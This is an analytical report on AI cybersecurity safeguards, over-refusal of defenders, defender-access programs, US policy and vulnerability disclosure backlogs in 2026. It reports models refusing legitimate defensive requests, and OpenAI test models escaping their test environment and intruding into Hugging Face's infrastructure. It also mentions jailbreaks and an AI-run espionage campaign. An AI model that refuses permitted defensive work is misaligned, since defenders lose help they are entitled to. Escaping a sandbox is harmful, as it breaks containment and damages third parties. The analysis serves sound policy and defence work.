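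Restricting closed models has become largely pointless for ordinary flaws, but it still matters for the most capable models. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that restriction is pointless altogether. It interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that nobody can keep strong offensive AI in well-behaved hands any longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports this for ordinary flaws. It lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, and exploit building is what Fable 5's classifiers block most strictly. But open models still lag the most capable closed ones by half a year, and the abilities that are still scarce may include the most damaging ones.

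### Effort and detection

The case for safeguards is that they delay attackers, make them work harder, and let developers see some of what the attackers are doing.

This argument is weak when it rests on price. AISI estimated that running a long simulated attack at the developers' advertised prices would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model of similar or slightly lower ability therefore saves money. The obstacles are the open-weight model's missing skill and, for anyone who wants the better model, the work of developing a jailbreak. Britain's NCSC, in its November account of AI-assisted attacks, mentioned illegally resold access to commercial models alongside open ones, so some attackers evidently still think the commercial models are worth paying for.

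Detection is a better argument for safeguards. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can notice a suspicious pattern and close the account. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI has described criminals' attempts to automate malware campaigns with its models and has banned accounts for suspicious activity. With Astra, OpenAI can also leave a suspect account open and have the model refuse a wider range of that account's requests. This is useful when the evidence is poor, because a wrongly suspected customer loses less than with a ban.

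In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Because the attackers used Anthropic's own model, Anthropic could see what they were doing and tell others. The case also counts against safeguards, since they failed to stop the model from doing most of the work before anyone intervened. Booz Allen, a consultancy with a large government security business, adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country.

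Such reports show that detection sometimes works, but not how often, because developers have no direct way to count the misuse they miss. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with its developer, so stricter safeguards may push some attackers to models where developers can't see them. Those attackers then have to work with a weaker model, at least for some months, and it isn't obvious whether that matters more than the lost chance to detect them.

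### Refusals in a student defence competition

The most detailed measurement of what defenders lose is *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026). They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Everyone who made a request had permission to do the work and a good reason for doing it, so any refusal was a mistake. The study examined answers from three models released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3.

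The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The tasks they refused most often were among the most important to a defender under attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off the ways into a machine), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% about incident response. They refused no requests about reading logs.

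The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning. But the students wrote the requests for whatever task they were working on, so part of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the wording.

However, the models were responding to more than forbidden words. The researchers trained one predictor of refusals on those words and authorisation statements alone, and another on a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning. Given a refused request and an answered one, the first predictor picked out the refused one 57.2% of the time and the second 82.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to attacks, and many defensive requests are too.

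Students who said that they were on the defending team, or that the exercise was authorised, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who said neither. When the researchers removed these statements from the refused requests, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, and it suggests that the statements themselves caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, in which attackers often claim to be security researchers.

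The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a statement of permission. That figure deserves little weight because the published percentages imply that this group had only about ten requests, roughly five of which were refused. They also imply that fewer than 150 of the 2,390 requests mentioned permission at all.

The study has other limits:

- The models are two years old, and the safeguards around current ones work differently. The rates say little about Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.
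- The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and they counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. A stricter definition would give lower rates.
- They sorted the requests with keyword rules too, which must have put some in the wrong group.
- All the requests were legitimate, so the study cannot say how many attackers the same refusals would have stopped.

Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, whereas Linder and colleagues want models to ignore what users say about themselves. A model should not become less willing to help because a user claims permission, but it cannot safely become more willing unless something outside the conversation confirms the claim.

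### False alarms in current models

For the models people use now, there is less evidence, and most of it comes from the companies. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) told customers to expect more friction than the company ultimately intends. It warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some that appears unrelated to security.

OpenAI's system card reports that under the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked it to write a demonstration exploit and 7.4% of tasks in which a tester imitates an attacker. With the exemptions that OpenAI gives to verified defenders, the same model completed 92% and 76.9%. OpenAI blocks this work on purpose, so the blocks are not classifier errors. But defenders write demonstration exploits to find out whether a flaw is real and which flaws to repair first, and without the exemption they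 lose nearly all of Astra's help with that step.

Complaints about Fable 5 began the day it was released. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". An Anthropic product manager acknowledged that the company would initially block some harmless requests. Most of the public anger that week was about the hidden limits on AI research, so it should not be counted as evidence about security work.

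Fable 5 handed users over to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early Anthropic data cited by Tech Jack Solutions. This rate covers all users, including the many who never mention security. If one session in fifty involved security work and the classifiers interrupted all of them, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate. Developers have also reported false alarms on ordinary server and configuration questions, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but nobody has counted them.

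Developers can reduce false alarms after release. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in testing. The drop of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks came with Fable 5.2 in November. Early complaints are therefore a poor guide to the burden on defenders today.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A safeguard's false alarm can block defenders while they are responding to an attack. This happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after an autonomous AI system got into part of its production infrastructure in July 2026 and moved through it over a weekend. The security team had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked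 the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material.

The Hugging Face team turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had blocked it. But Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to stop, so by its own standard such a block would be an error.

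Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that five days after the disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals when the models escaped the test environment. OpenAI later said, based on tests it ran after the incident, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it.

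The incident is evidence for both sides. Full safeguards might well have stopped the attacking models, which had weakened ones, but working safeguards also stopped the defenders from investigating. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. The company was more restrained in its disclosure, writing that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before they need one.

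That advice limits how much defenders lose. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can choose models without restrictions. But a defender whose request is refused can also switch to an open-weight model, which is roughly as capable as the best closed models were half a year ago. Hugging Face could do this during a weekend emergency because running AI models is its business. A hospital or a small town would need people who know how to run the model, and either suitable hardware or a contract with someone who has it.

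### Why most blocks hit honest users

Attackers are rare among the people who ask AI models about security, which greatly affects how to interpret a classifier's errors. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a developer receives one million security requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
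|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 | 50,940 |
| Allowed | 10 | 949,050 | 949,060 |

The classifier makes few mistakes of either kind, yet only 990 of its 50,940 blocks, or about 2%, hit an attacker. In general, if p is the malicious share of requests, s the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones that it blocks, then

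share of blocks that hit an attacker = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Because so few requests come from attackers, the share of blocks that hit attackers depends far more on how often the classifier blocks harmless requests than on how often it blocks attackers' requests. Cutting harmless blocks by 60% would raise that share to almost 5%. To raise it to half, the classifier could block only about one in every thousand harmless requests.

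At a share of 2%, the classifier blocks about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one. It is still worth using if stopping one malicious request prevents more than 50 times the harm that one mistaken block causes. Stopping a request that could lead to an attack on a hospital easily meets this condition, especially when a mistaken block only means that the user gets a slightly weaker answer a few seconds later.

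The test is harder to pass when attackers can get help elsewhere. If nine in ten of the blocked attackers get the same help from an open-weight model, the classifier effectively prevents only 99 malicious requests while still blocking 49,950 harmless ones, and the required ratio rises from about 50 to about 500. Almost no ratio would be high enough for a flaw like those in the Amazon report, because Kimi K2.7 could find it too and nearly every attacker could switch models. Very few attackers could do so for an exploit that only the newest closed models can build, so the ratio stays near 50 until open-weight models can build it too.

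Such averages count all mistaken blocks equally, but the Hugging Face case shows that some do more harm than others. A student who has to rephrase a question loses a minute, while a security team responding to a break-in can lose critical hours. The people who do the most security work are also the most likely to set off a cybersecurity classifier, so the most harmful mistakes probably fall on a fairly small group. A developer that could identify and exempt the senders of half the harmless requests would cut its mistaken blocks from 49,950 to 24,975 and stop just as many attackers, as long as it exempted no attackers.

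## Giving defenders access before everyone else

Defender-first access means giving vetted defenders a stronger or less restricted model before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. A developer that knew which of its users were defenders could stop blocking them. The developer checks who the users are, gives them the model, and monitors what they do with it. It hopes that maintainers will fix the flaws these users find before attackers have anything similar, but it doesn't control the repairs or its competitors.

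Access programs can help defenders in two ways. Early access to a new model lets them look for flaws before attackers can, but this advantage ends once similar models become widely available. Loosening the blocks on a model that is already public means fewer of their legitimate requests are blocked by mistake, and this benefit lasts as long as the program does. Anthropic began with early access and OpenAI with fewer blocks, but both now offer some of each.

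### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs, and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic said at the time that it still had to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs, so the main protection against misuse was the choice of partners.

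Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits pay for running Anthropic's own model, which can find a flaw and suggest a repair. Only the donations could pay someone to review and release the repair.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

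By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also wrote that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal in coordinated disclosure. Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document, for many of the early findings. Once a fix is out and Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had those details in April. But a hash can't show that a flaw was serious or that the total number of flaws is right. Fixes that maintainers announce themselves are better evidence, because the maintainers have examined the flaws and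 have no reason to exaggerate them.

Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review gives him some support, but it reached the weaker conclusion that the gain in this skill is unclear.

### How long a head start has to be

Suppose a developer holds a model back from the public for H days while its partners use it. A partner takes f days to find a particular flaw, the maintainer takes r days to write and release the fix, and L is again the patch latency on a given system. Attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere after C days, from a rival or as an open-weight download. The head start protects that system fully, without keeping the model from the public for longer than is useful, if

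f + r + L ≤ H ≤ C.

If the developer releases the model before the system is patched, attackers may be able to use it to exploit the flaw before the patch arrives. If the developer waits longer than C, honest users go without the model while attackers use a different one. If f + r + L is already greater than C, no value of H will work, and only faster repair or an earlier start would help.

Say a partner finds a flaw on day 20 and the maintainer releases a fix on day 60. A company that runs the software on its own servers can install the fix the same day. A customer that takes 30 days to patch finishes on day 90, and one that takes 90 days finishes on day 150.

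Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. With these figures, which are invented but fairly ordinary, the company with its own servers would have finished three days before the release. The two customers would have needed another 27 and 87 days. Some partners had a few more weeks because they started using Mythos Preview before the announcement.

However, if Fable 5's classifiers held, its release did not give attackers the full abilities of a Mythos model, and C was the more important limit. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months, so they would have matched Mythos Preview in October or early November, which leaves both customers enough time. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have such models within six to twelve months.

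One rival, OpenAI, was much faster. It released GPT-5.5 in late April, little more than two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and The Decoder reported that the model matched Mythos in AISI's attack tests. For a group that could jailbreak GPT-5.5, as AISI's specialists did, C may have been closer to 16 days than to 200. Very few partners could have found a flaw, fixed it and installed the patch in 16 days.

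The period from April to June was therefore long enough for companies that repair their own online services quickly, but too short for most software that customers install themselves. Slower organisations depended on the safeguards of the models that came next. In this case, early access had to be combined with blocking requests to give them enough time, although the two are often presented as alternatives.

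The calculation also assumes that nobody finds the flaw without the new model. OpenAI found a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser while testing GPT-5.5 for safety, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the patch prompted five of the six registered Firefox entries to withdraw. Several contestants had presumably built their entries on the same flaw, so a defender who finds a flaw with a new model can't assume that nobody else knows about it.

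### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing covers about 200 organisations, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to reach many more of them. Until October, the program offered one level of reduced blocking on some Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October it has had three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models, and Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members to the highest tier. The table is based on Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

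| Tier | Who can apply | Main work it unlocks | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
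| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None |

Red Team Access lets users do much of the work that Fable 5 otherwise blocks as high-risk dual use. A penetration testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for a CVE. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. This is a reasonable way to admit small firms, although a new one has to wait a year.

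Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may also block some work that a tier permits.

The security team at Hugging Face would have been an obvious candidate for Defense Access, which covers the kind of investigation that the commercial models refused to help with. But even a two-day review is too slow for a company that has just discovered an intruder, so the program mainly helps organisations that apply before they need it. Demand seems to be high, since Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target.

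### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its program as a pilot on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

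OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access in May with an example. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. It wrote one for a verified defender, but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would also help with running it. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to be much more capable. OpenAI's safeguards still blocked verified defenders from using GPT-5.5 to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems.

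In August OpenAI divided the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing exploits that combine several flaws:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
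| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests because it removed only the safeguards around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. A company that wants to exempt verified users from refusals has to train a different model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber, or train a single model to respond differently to those users. The test included only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday work such as reviewing code.

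On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope a researcher sets. The model is initially available to selected Daybreak Red customers, who need separate approval to use it. In OpenAI's tests on known Linux flaws, it reproduced 1,724 and built working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

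The Firefox results are more useful for defenders. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. This kind of result should satisfy Schneier, since Mozilla can confirm or dispute it.

OpenAI, meanwhile, now offers independent researchers less than it did in August, when it described both tiers as available to approved individuals. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, which no longer reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and reduces them on GPT-6 Astra only for users in an organisation approved for Red. OpenAI therefore treats a verified lone researcher roughly like an ordinary customer on its best general model, although Blue still reduces refusals on less capable models such as GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's Defense Access is more generous to individuals, giving them the Mythos models,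 but only for defensive tasks.

### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this gives them a new kind of power over the security industry, where companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. A penetration testing firm that fails a review has to compete without that access against firms that have it.

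OpenAI and Anthropic both publish eligibility rules, and Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Some discretion is hard to avoid when a developer has to judge whether a stranger is honest. But one of OpenAI's criteria is how much an applicant can strengthen the broader security ecosystem, which probably favours large, well-known companies. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An appeal to someone outside the company would make mistakes easier to correct. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind.

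Any verified account is also worth stealing. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model) at least every seven days. This is weak protection by itself, because a thief could do a lot in a week with a model that builds exploits in hours. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require login methods that a fake website cannot capture, and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires such login methods, along with background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on network connections. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts in September, and checks that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber come from an approved network address.

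These measures make theft harder, but they don't stop an employee with legitimate access from attacking someone. To guard against that, a developer mostly has to rely on monitoring. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data for this purpose, except for the internal work of organisations already exempt from retention. The exception is understandable because those organisations often have confidential systems, but it leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong.

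The model may also do something its user never intended. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced refusals in a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry a risk of unintended actions as well as misuse. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and monitor the model's actions, which a small team is less likely to have the staff to do.

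### Reaching people who cannot use the models themselves

A volunteer who maintains a widely used library may not have time to apply for a program, let alone check hundreds of possible flaws. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began on 22 June, provides people as well as models. OpenAI runs it with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers first ask the maintainers what they need. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess how serious each flaw is. They also write and test patches, but the maintainers decide which to accept.

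The first projects included Python, Go and cURL. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, proposed 64 code changes and reported 51 issues, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI said at the launch that dozens of patches had already gone into the software. The engineers had to check the findings manually because the models also produced many false positives, which would have wasted maintainers' time.

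The difficulty is that this work takes a lot of skilled labour. Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the first effort and now offers each selected project one engineer for a week. Important open-source projects far outnumber the available engineers, and each project will keep receiving reports after its week ends. The engineers try to leave behind lasting improvements, such as automated tests and tools for sorting reports.

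Organisations can also get some of the benefit without direct access to a restricted model. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security product has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code. Users receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos to build an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can steer the model towards harm. An attacker who gained access to such a product could still learn about flaws in the code it scans, but would find it much harder to use the model against anyone else.

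Security tools with a built-in model seem better for most organisations than a verified account. A small hospital doesn't need to build exploits, and it probably buys its security tools from a company that could include a model in them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both working with security companies, but Claude Security is available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, so the smallest organisations will have to wait until their suppliers adopt it or something similar.

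Money is less of an obstacle than it was in April. Anthropic has created a $35 million fund of credits for work on open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. As with Glasswing, though, the credits pay for computing but not for maintainers' time.

### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order covers early access to models, help for organisations that run critical infrastructure, and coordination of repairs.

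The order gave federal agencies 60 days to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

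Early government access uses up some of the head start, because competitors keep developing their models in the meantime. If the partners in the earlier example received a model 30 days later, the slowest customer would finish on day 180 instead of day 150, and open-weight models might catch up at about that time. The delay may be worthwhile because the government has many important systems of its own to repair, but a developer could avoid most of it by giving the government and the first partners access at the same time. Nothing in the order prevents this, because the 30 days are a maximum and the framework is voluntary.

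The order also directed CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to make security tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate. This provision covers those Glasswing was least likely to reach, but a rural hospital with a powerful model still needs someone who can act on the model's findings.

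The most visible result so far is a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The order called for a body to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. Without one, ten companies may scan the same library and send its maintainer ten versions of the same report. The government announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it, and companies take part voluntarily.

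At the launch, the White House said that Gold Eagle was already receiving information about vulnerabilities and prioritising patches, CyberScoop reported. This suggests that Gold Eagle is active, but a useful measure of success would be how many flaws owners have patched sooner because of Gold Eagle. Anthropic said in August that it had supported Gold Eagle's work. It also reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, which is close to the joint selection of partners that the order describes.

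Government involvement partly answers the complaint that private companies choose the defenders, but it may leave other countries worse off. Gold Eagle is for US critical infrastructure, and a foreign electricity company that applies for Anthropic's highest tier must pass a review in which the US government takes part. The suspension in June had already shown that an American order could cut off foreign users without warning. Foreign defenders do have some access. Glasswing's June partners came from more than 15 countries, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to Britain's AISI for testing. Foreign defenders also benefit when an American company fixes software they use, but for software used mainly in their own country, they need their own access or an open-weight model.

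## From an AI finding to a released fix

Glasswing's first partners found thousands of serious flaws, but finding flaws protects users only once they are fixed. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that progress in software security now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. The figures it has published since support this, at least for open-source software.

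### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Suppose a model scans an open-source video library and reports that a damaged file could let an attacker take over the program that opens it. Anthropic's usual process for such a finding has eight steps:

1. The finding starts as a candidate, which is only the model's hypothesis, and joins a list for people to check.
2. A researcher, usually at one of six outside security firms, tries to reproduce the problem.
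3. If the flaw is real, the researcher rates its severity again and checks whether a fix already exists.
4. The maintainer receives a private report, with a suggested patch where possible.
5. The maintainer acknowledges the report.
6. The maintainer writes a patch or adapts the suggested one, tests it and releases it.
7. The maintainer may publish an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and usually carries a CVE or an identifier from the code-hosting site GitHub.
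8. Anthropic publishes the technical details.

Anthropic skips the second and third steps for some findings and sends them straight to the maintainer, often at the maintainer's request. This is faster, but the maintainer then has to work out which findings are real.

OpenAI follows a similar sequence. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every finding before it goes out, and a program manager handles the correspondence. A member of the disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software. If a maintainer doesn't respond, OpenAI may send the report to a national coordination centre or disclose it publicly.

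The eighth step usually has a deadline, because a company facing no publication date can leave a flaw unfixed for years while other people find it and use it. By convention, researchers publish after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first. If the video library's maintainer releases a fix on day 30, the details come out around day 75, giving users about 45 days to install the fix. If the maintainer never releases one, the details come out on day 90.

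### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

The best public data on how AI findings move through these steps comes from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which counts the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The May figures in the table are from Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), which recorded the dashboard as it stood on 22 May. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

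| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

In the 164 days between the two dates, the number of reports rose by 3,491, or about 21 a day, and the number of patches rose by 532, or about three a day. If r is the daily number of reports, p the daily number of patches and S₀ the backlog at the start, the backlog after t days is

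S = S₀ + (r − p)t.

The backlog therefore grew by about 18 flaws a day and roughly tripled. If Anthropic had stopped sending reports on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear it.

The share of reports with a patch doubled over the same period as maintainers worked through the older reports. But the number of flaws that remain open also rose, which benefits attackers.

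Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches among the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. So the backlog probably contains a smaller share of dangerous flaws than the original reports did.

Findings also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real, but only 1,862 had gone on to a maintainer by this route. Some of the remaining 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not had the capacity to report. Nobody had yet reviewed roughly 28,000 further candidates, so maintainers would still have plenty of work if they became three times as fast.

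### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic misses some fixes because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to notice the change by scanning the code with Claude. Nobody knows how many fixes go unannounced. Even if Anthropic had missed as many patches as it counted, about 3,800 reported flaws would still have been open in November.

Many of the reports were also too recent to count fairly as neglected. If Anthropic sent them at an even pace, about 1,900 were less than 90 days old on 2 November. But even if all 629 patches were for older reports, maintainers would have patched only about a fifth of those.

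Some of the open reports will never lead to a patch. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers. The outside firms had not checked these, so they may include false alarms, and the 94.2% figure doesn't apply to them. The figure is generous even for the findings the firms did check, because it counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code that nobody can normally reach.

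The May snapshot covers only Mythos Preview, while the November one includes other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November totals for reports and acknowledgements were lower than October's because the company stopped counting many duplicates among its own reports, along with some findings it had withdrawn. Maintainers had presumably already received many of those reports, so 21 a day probably understates how many they had to read.

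The severity ratings need a larger correction. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own software, but the outside firms also disagreed with the model. By May, they had confirmed the severity of only 62.4% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical.

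Garrity, who works at the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. He doubts the high rate of real findings too, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. His first objection is stronger, because the mismatch in patch counts has no obvious explanation, whereas a duplicate can be a real flaw and a slow fix does not make a finding false.

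His figures seem to come from Anthropic's update of 26 August, which would put the pace at about 3.4 patches a day before that date and 3.1 after it. The number of reports grew enormously over those months, but there is no sign that maintainers fixed them any faster.

None of these corrections is large enough to close a gap of more than six reports for every patch. The backlog almost certainly grew, though the estimate of its size could be off by a thousand or more.

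### Companies that fix their own code

Companies that own the affected code have been much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the pace of the open-source program.

Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the work. A company that scans its own code can give the finding straight to the engineers who wrote it. It doesn't have to report the flaw privately to a stranger, wait for a reply or negotiate over publication. If the software runs only on the company's own servers, the company doesn't have to publish an advisory either. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who may hear about the flaw from someone they have never met.

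The example of Firefox suggests that having paid staff matters more than keeping the code secret. Its code is public, but Mozilla employs engineers to maintain it and can assign them to security for a month.

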